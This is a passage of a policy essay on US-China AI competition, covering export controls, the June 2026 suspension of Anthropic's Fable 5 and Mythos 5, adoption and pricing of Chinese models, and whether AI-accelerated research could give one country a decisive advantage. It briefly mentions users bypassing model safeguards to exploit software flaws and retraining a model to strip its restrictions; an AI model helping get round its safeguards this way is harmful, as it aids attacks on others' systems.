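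Cloud companies can act faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A refiner with its own servers would have been harder to disrupt.

Model weights give a supplier the least control because the customer has a complete copy. Beijing could still withhold the next version, which would matter more as the old one fell behind. A Chinese model can also spread official views, and Luong notes that such models may censor political topics. But the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to answer questions the original avoided, so users with enough skill can remove some of this influence.

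Open model weights may have more effect on technical standards. Developers who learn to use Qwen write tools for it, and those tools give other developers a reason to choose Qwen too. Users come to depend partly on China, but a ministry that runs Kimi on Nvidia chips also depends on the United States for more chips.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models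 off for everyone.

Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws.

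The cut-off was short. On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again, starting with more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

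The June letter relied on a new legal basis by treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated using software over the internet as not an export, as long as the customer received no code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

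The order changed how some foreign governments saw their position, although Washington made no demands of them and so was not attempting coercion. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Europeans had already worried about an American "kill switch". According to the technology site The Decoder, the European Commission warned that such measures must not discriminate and called for more technological independence. More than 100 American and allied cyber security experts asked Washington to lift the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Some prominent critics said the order had hurt the United States and pushed allies away.

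Z.ai took advantage of the order by releasing GLM-5.2 within days and writing on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Its shares rose by more than 30% in a day, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But some countries looked for alternatives outside China. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean models, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier.

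The order probably persuaded more organisations to prepare a backup than to abandon American models. Fortune (2026) reported later that month that 43% of respondents in one survey still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding which AI to use. No European AI company came close to the leading American laboratories in scale, so switching to a local supplier would have meant accepting a weaker model.

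### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models overtook American models in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, according to Luong. In November 2025, researchers from MIT and Hugging Face reported that Chinese developers had accounted for about 17% of downloads over the previous year, compared with about 16% for American developers. From 8 November to 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded large models were Chinese. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had nearly one billion downloads, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

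Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Download figures also leave out ChatGPT, Claude and other closed models, which can't be downloaded. China's lead is therefore in open models, where the strongest American companies mostly don't compete.

The marketplace OpenRouter covers both open and closed models, so it allows a fairer comparison. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of the marketplace's tokens in an average week over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in their best weeks. In the second week of June 2026, the four most used models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

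OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and switch easily. Its data exclude the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly and the companies that buy models through contracts with cloud providers, so they could overstate China's share of the whole market. They also leave out organisations that run Chinese weights on their own computers, and could therefore understate some kinds of Chinese influence.

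Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. Suppose Chinese models handled 60% of the output on such a service at $3.48 per million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price in June, and American models handled 40% at $50, the price of Claude Fable 5. The Chinese models would earn only about 9% of the revenue. The real difference is probably smaller, since most American models cost less than Fable 5. It still matters for power because revenue pays for chips and research.

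Rough estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, imply that 16% to 24% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong cites his best-known figure, 80%, but Casado later explained that he meant 80% of start-ups using open models, which he put at 20% to 30% of all start-ups. Larger companies also use Chinese models, including Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service.

Chinese models may have the most influence in poorer countries and in places where American companies offer no service. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where a monthly subscription to an American chatbot costs several days' wages.

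### Whether Chinese models are still cheaper

China's price advantage was clear at the start of 2026. In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. These prices assume three input tokens for every output token. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price was less than a fourteenth of Fable 5's, but that comparison is less fair because Fable 5 was a much stronger model.

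After Kimi K3 launched in July, Chatham House noted that it was much cheaper per million output tokens than the leading American models. But few organisations have enough chips to run it themselves, so most users have to pay a company to host it. If that company is American, it gets some of the money that customers spend on a Chinese model.

The price per token can also mislead. The cost of a task is

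cost per task = price per token × tokens used.

A model priced at a quarter as much per token saves the customer nothing if it generates four times as many tokens for the same task. This is a particular problem with reasoning models, which may generate many pages of working before a short answer.

By the end of 2026, American companies had taken back the price lead on some measures. Artificial Analysis found in November that Meta's Muse Ember was the cheapest model with a score of 36 on its new index. DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash had scored 32 in October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. The best Chinese models scored well above Muse Ember, and these results don't show whose models were cheapest at that level. But customers who want the cheapest adequate model no longer have to choose a Chinese one.

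If that continues, Chinese companies will have to rely more on openness than on price. Even if a closed American model becomes very cheap, a hospital can't use it while keeping patient records on its own computers, and a foreign ministry could still be cut off from it.

### China's international body and export rules

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Pakistan and Russia. Chatham House describes all of them as Global South countries, though Russia is an unusual fit. President Xi Jinping promised to help such countries build skills and close the "AI and digital divides". China also plans to offer about 5,000 training places through groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

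Chinese training and WAICO membership could influence which rules governments adopt and which systems their engineers know how to use. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to shape those rules would have little influence if Chinese models were not widely used. But joining requires little of a government, and a member can take Chinese training while buying American chips. Changes that members make to their laws or purchasing because of WAICO would be better evidence of its influence, but the organisation is too new to judge by that.

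Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which make its offer attractive. Chinese authorities discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chatham House adds that the talks covered whether foreigners could download the weights.

On 16 October China published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for national defence. They could also restrict exports of models that have at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities (Chan Ho-Him, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Kimi K3 is above the parameter limit and DeepSeek V4 is below it.

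The draft is milder than a ban on open weights. It promises simpler licensing for open-source releases and exempts technology already public, so it would not affect copies of K3 already downloaded. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

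The draft also exempts foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. The American order in June did almost the reverse by restricting that kind of access. A government that wants leverage has good reason to prefer online services, because it can cut them off later. If Beijing used the rules to steer foreign customers from downloads to Chinese servers, it would gain power over each customer but lose some who chose Chinese models to avoid that kind of dependence.

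### American exports and proposed bans

The US government wants other countries to buy American chips, cloud services, models and applications as a package, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote such exports. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. These sales give the United States more lasting leverage than selling model subscriptions would, because a country that has built its data centres around Nvidia hardware can't easily change supplier.

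The June order made the package harder to sell, because a foreign government now has to consider that Washington might withdraw the best model after the data centre is built. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at other suppliers, including Chinese ones, until Washington made its criteria clear. Limits on dangerous models may still be justified if they prevent serious attacks, but American officials would lose less trust if they explained in advance when they would impose such limits.

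Some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out of the United States. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The No Adversarial AI Act, a narrower bill introduced that June, would stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival countries. It is easier to defend because agencies handle sensitive data. A model running on an agency's own servers would not automatically send that data to China, but in US government tests, DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber attacks than comparable American ones.

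A general ban on Chinese models would divide American business. It would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, which Kyle Chan thinks are starting to undermine their plans to recover the cost of their data centres. But it would raise costs for start-ups and companies such as Airbnb, giving them strong commercial reasons to oppose it. It would also be hard to enforce against weights already on thousands of private computers.

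Other American companies prefer to compete directly with Chinese open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers to open-source AI in the United States, and Nvidia has released the open-weight Nemotron 3.5. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models from any country, since people need chips to run them. An American ban would not apply in Indonesia or Kenya, where a good American open-weight model could win over developers who would otherwise choose Qwen or Kimi.

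## Whether a lead of months can become decisive

A country that trails by a few months can often buy or build a substitute for the leader's models before it loses much. That would change if the leader's models began to improve faster than everyone else's. Some influential people in American AI expect this because AI models are starting to do AI research.

### The argument and who makes it

The argument has four premises.

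1. AI systems can speed up AI research.
2. The laboratory with the best models and the most compute gains the most from this.
3. Its lead therefore grows.
4. A large enough lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. Those who expect one think advanced AI could invent new weapons, disable an enemy's forces through cyber attack or run factories that mass-produce drones. They also assume that the leader can control the AI it builds, since otherwise being first may give its country no advantage.

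Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI research suddenly accelerated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage". In an earlier pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Kimi K3's third place in July 2026 suggests that having the best models of 2025, at least, did not put companies out of reach.

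### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armed forces to exist by 2028, and the paper describes two possibilities for where the competition could stand by then.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories release in 2028. In the second, Washington does neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains power by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

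The paper's case for a growing lead starts with compute. More chips already allow more experiments, and as models do more of the research, more chips will also add research labor. The paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months. Its second scenario is also in tension with the fourth premise, since China gains power in that scenario without having the best model. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

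Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. They would deprive its Chinese competitors of chips, stop them from training on Claude's answers and help American companies sell AI abroad. That is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make them false. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also thinks the leading companies could widen the gap by running more automated researchers than their rivals, even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

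### How a lead grows

Suppose that two laboratories both double their models' capability every six months and that one is six months behind. The leader is always twice as capable, and the gap never changes. Now suppose that AI research assistants cut the leader's doubling time to three months while the follower's stays at six. After *t* months, the ratio between them is

R(t) = 2 × 2^(t/3) / 2^(t/6) = 2^(1 + t/6).

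| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Months since the leader was at the follower's level | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| 24 | 512 | 16 | 32 | 15 | 30 |

After a year the leader is eight times as capable as the follower, which would need 18 months to reach that level at its own pace. But the lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and that would be only nine months. For the first six months this measure wouldn't change. If American models began to pull away like this, the standard estimates would be slow to show it.

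The example depends on the follower never speeding up. Suppose instead that any laboratory's doubling time falls to three months once its models are good enough to help with research. The follower reaches that level six months after the leader and then improves just as fast. The ratio settles at four and the lag stays at six months. The lag keeps growing only if the leader has something the follower can't get, such as more chips or methods that stay secret.

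However, a constant lag in time can become a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. If both sides eventually double their capability every month, a six-month lead becomes a 64-fold (2^6) advantage. This is the strongest version of Aschenbrenner's claim because it doesn't require the follower to fall further behind in time.

How much a capability ratio matters for power also depends on what has doubled. If capability means effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), a factor of eight may not be decisive. DeepSeek has less than a thirty-sixth of OpenAI's compute, but its models have stayed within months of the frontier.

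### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the first premise. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D") explains that "leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

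Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each was. The measured rise in automation is too large to dismiss, but Claude was in effect rating its own work. The share of tasks that is automated also differs from the share of progress that comes from automation, because the quarter of the work people still do may matter most if it includes choosing which ideas to pursue.

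Estimates based on staff opinion have other problems. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported in *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them (METR 2026).

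When AI makes research staff faster, progress speeds up by less, because staff still wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that research staff working five times as fast would be enough. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

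Between August and October, METR studied Anthropic using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews. According to the website Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

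Doubling the pace halves the doubling time, so the worked example above is close to what METR thinks has happened at Anthropic. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Chinese laboratories also use AI, including Claude, in their research. If they have sped up by a similar amount, Anthropic's gain has not increased its lead over them.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code, the technology site Decrypt reported. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

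The two statements may describe different periods or use different definitions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others use it only for technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is automating research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents could do much research. Epoch AI notes that the change came at about the time reasoning models appeared.

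### Choosing experiments

If models could write code but could not judge which experiments were worth running, people would remain the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming. It gave 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

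They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They then calculated

M = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an M of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. Since December 2025, M has doubled about every three months for the best models, compared with every 14 months before.

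This is the best evidence that AI can help with the judgement involved in research as well as the labour, though it is narrower than the headline figure suggests. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The problems also came with a clear, quick measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the M of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so these problems may not have required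 one.

### What could hold the leader back

Good ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues model research as a loop. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Growth accelerates without extra staff or chips only if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is how many percent faster algorithms improve when existing algorithms are 1% better, e₂ is how many percent faster research progresses when models are 1% more capable, and e₃ is how many percent more capable models become when algorithms are 1% more efficient. If e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.8 and e₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If models become twice as useful for research, so that e₂ is 1.6, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up.

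Using data available in September, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9% and rising, so the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining. They think better choice of experiments could push it over the threshold, but mainly in a laboratory that AI runs almost entirely. A leader can still pull away without a self-sustaining loop, because it only needs to improve faster than its rivals.

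People can also slow the loop. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 3.6 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of that 80% could only make it five times as fast. Anthropic already faces this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that better models alone can't sustain an acceleration. They also have to need less computing power, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers. Chinese laboratories have long experience of making models more efficient in this way.

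Experiments take time and compute however clever the researcher is. If a full training run takes three months, a laboratory with a million AI researchers still has to wait for the result, although it can learn a lot from smaller runs. A shortage of chips would slow everyone down, but it would slow Chinese laboratories more. Compute therefore limits how fast the leader can go, but it is also one of the main reasons its lead might grow.

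Leaks and copying help the follower most directly. They could limit how many months it lags behind but still leave a large difference in capability. Suppose that every new method reaches Chinese laboratories within six months and that they need another three to train a model with it. The methods in their models would then never be more than nine months behind. But if the leader's capability doubled every three months, a nine-month lag would mean an eightfold difference in capability.

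A leading company can also keep its best research models to itself, which would stop rivals from distilling them or using them as assistants. But it would lose sales, and it needs that revenue to pay for chips.

### Objections to a single winner

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society disputes the idea of a decisive advantage in AI. He argues that no level of AI capability makes its owner all-powerful, and that competitors can and will copy whatever the leader builds. America's nuclear monopoly, by comparison, lasted only four years. He adds that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank while Washington was tightening its chip controls, and that the idea's loudest promoters are AI laboratories and investors who want public money and light regulation.

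The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even when it alone had atomic bombs, so the nuclear example is relevant. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI model may help design its successor, and atomic bombs did not help design better ones. The argument for a growing lead also requires only that one side keep advancing faster, not that the race have a finish line. Graylin's history is weak evidence against such a lead, because most of the narrowing happened before AI did much research. His estimate of a gap of two to three months is also shorter than the broadest tests supported, even in July.

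Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, makes a different objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He divides the competition into several parts, including the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. Kahl therefore expects "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in advanced models and services and Chinese companies ahead in spreading cheaper systems and building AI into machines.

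Anthropic would answer that the best models are an input to everything else. It expects them to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in models would become a lead in those fields too. Kahl's view fits the world of 2026 better, since American models have led for years and the United States still doesn't have more robots than China. Anthropic could still be right about later models. The disagreement is largely about how much of the work in a factory or a chip plant is thinking, which AI can speed up, rather than building and testing things.

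### From research to usable power

A laboratory discovery has to become a working system before a government can use it to coerce anyone. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". But Graylin writes that approving a model for classified American military networks can take more than 12 months, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a Claude model that was 20 months old. He concludes that a lead would be useless unless its holder was willing to use an untested system in an all-out first strike, which would bring devastating retaliation.

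If testing and production delay both sides equally, the gap between them stays the same, but the weaker side gets warning and time to disperse its forces, repair its networks or build more weapons. AI could shorten the testing, and cyber attacks need much less of it. But dominating another great power would take more than cyber attacks, and new submarines or missile defences would still need shipyards, factories and trials.

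The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is fair, but if nobody can picture what such an AI would do, there are no good grounds for confidence that a few months' lead in building it would be enough to neutralise an arsenal.

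### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival might act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, predicted that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain control through AI. States could start with spying and covert cyber attacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage should deter each side from trying to pull far ahead. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

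Sabotage could matter even if it only delayed a programme. In the example above, the leader is eight times as capable as the follower after a year. If an attack stopped the leader's research for three of those months, the leader would end the year only four times as capable.

A threat to attack a rival's AI project is harder to make credible than a nuclear threat. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how capable a rival's unreleased model is or how fast it is improving. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Rendall and colleagues add that cyber attacks might not work, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act.

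Trying for a decisive lead would still be dangerous, although those doubts weaken the proposal as a way of keeping the peace. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. A government that expected to lose the ability to interfere would have reason to act early, perhaps on poor information. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

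## The Cold War comparison and its effects on policy

American politicians and executives often describe the competition in AI as a race and take much of their language from the Cold War. An official who believes the US is in a race has a reason to drop safety rules, restrict trade and distrust offers of cooperation, even if China is not racing.

### From Sputnik to "Winning the Race"

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and passed a law funding more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. People have since used "Sputnik moment" for any foreign success that shocks a country into a large response.

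AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google in China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", one early use of the phrase in AI. Within two months of Ke's defeat, Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI, although officials must have begun drafting it earlier.

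On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, a group of about 25 senior party leaders. He called AI a "lead goose" because it could pull other technologies along, and said it would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. He also wanted AI to be safe and controllable. Americans are therefore not the only ones who describe AI in competitive terms, but Xi was talking about industry and productivity, not superhuman machines.

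Talk of an AI race began in the United States with China's 2017 plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors.

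The language became official in the next few years. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison overstated R1's achievement, because Sputnik did something no American satellite had done, while R1 reproduced an ability that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier.

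In July 2025 the White House titled its national AI strategy *Winning the Race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the strategy as calling it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In 2026 a witness before Congress compared selling advanced chips to China to selling rockets to the Soviets. By June, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

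### Four claims inside the comparison

The Cold War comparison contains at least four claims: that there are two rivals, that they want the same thing, that one of them can finish first, and that the leader can keep the technology from the other. Some earlier contests fit these claims better than others.

| Claim | Nuclear weapons | Space race | Industrial competition | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
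| Two rivals | Mostly | Yes | No | Two countries, many companies |
| One goal | A force that could survive an attack | A Moon landing, after 1961 | Many goals | Disputed |
| A finishing line | No | Yes, in July 1969 | No | None agreed |
| A containable technology | Partly | Partly | Rarely for long | Chips partly, published weights hardly at all |

Only the space race had a clear finish line, which politicians chose. In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in large rockets and had just sent the first person into orbit. President Kennedy picked a Moon landing partly because his advisers thought the United States had a good chance of getting there first. The landing brought prestige, but it gave the United States no new power to coerce the Soviet Union. The nuclear arms race continued long after both countries had the bomb, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

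The AI race has no agreed endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former White House official, told Brookings that nobody will be notified when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and that some people could argue a form of it already exists. A government that sets out to win the AI race can therefore declare victory at any time or not at all.

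The contest over computer chips in the 1980s may be a better guide. Japanese companies overtook American ones in world sales in the middle of the decade, and many Americans expected Japan to dominate electronics. American companies regained the lead in the early 1990s with more profitable processors, but some of the most valuable parts of the industry went to two countries that few people had seen as competitors. South Korea took much of the memory business, and Taiwan became the leading contract manufacturer.

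Chips are most comparable to rockets in how well governments can contain them. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments can restrict them in ways that wouldn't work for a file of model weights. But far more private businesses use AI chips for ordinary commercial work than need a large rocket. A closer Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western allies limited sales of computers and machine tools to communist countries until 1994. In 1972 Washington let a Vermont company sell the Soviet Union more than 160 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings. Critics later blamed the sale for more accurate Soviet missiles, though how much it helped is still disputed. Cold War officials found it hard to judge goods with both civilian and military uses, and officials today have the same difficulty with chips.

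Trade is another difference. The United States and the Soviet Union bought little from each other, so neither could hurt the other much by cutting off trade. American and Chinese companies trade hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year, and each government controls something that the other's industries need.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In their 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another towards superintelligence (usually defined as AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) and using China as a justification. At the time, China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential advisers doubted that it was close.

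Chinese policy documents partly support this view. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's chips under state control, which a crash programme would probably require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls the country "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its officials take AI very seriously but mainly want to put it to practical use.

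There is evidence on the other side. In its latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but it appears in the country's most important planning document. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made it his company's primary objective. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi promised to help poorer countries develop AI skills, which suggests that he wants political influence from AI as well as economic growth.

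Edelman also disagrees with part of the usual account. He thinks talk of a race in the United States largely serves to justify policies that people want for other reasons, but that in China it is more deeply built into politics and economics.

Low spending is weak evidence about what Chinese companies want. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on giant training runs whatever its ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories with so few chips. The laboratories' priorities might change if they had more.

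Judging by the public record, Beijing had probably not begun a crash programme for superintelligence, though some Chinese companies would like to build it. Several of the writers who argue this have worked together or rely on one another's research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. China could still get close to superintelligence without making it a national goal, because its laboratories follow whatever research direction American ones take.

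A country can keep racing after its rival has dropped out. The original Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb quickly, and in late 1944 an Allied mission found strong evidence of this. Work on the American bomb continued, and only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

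### Racing as a choice between two games

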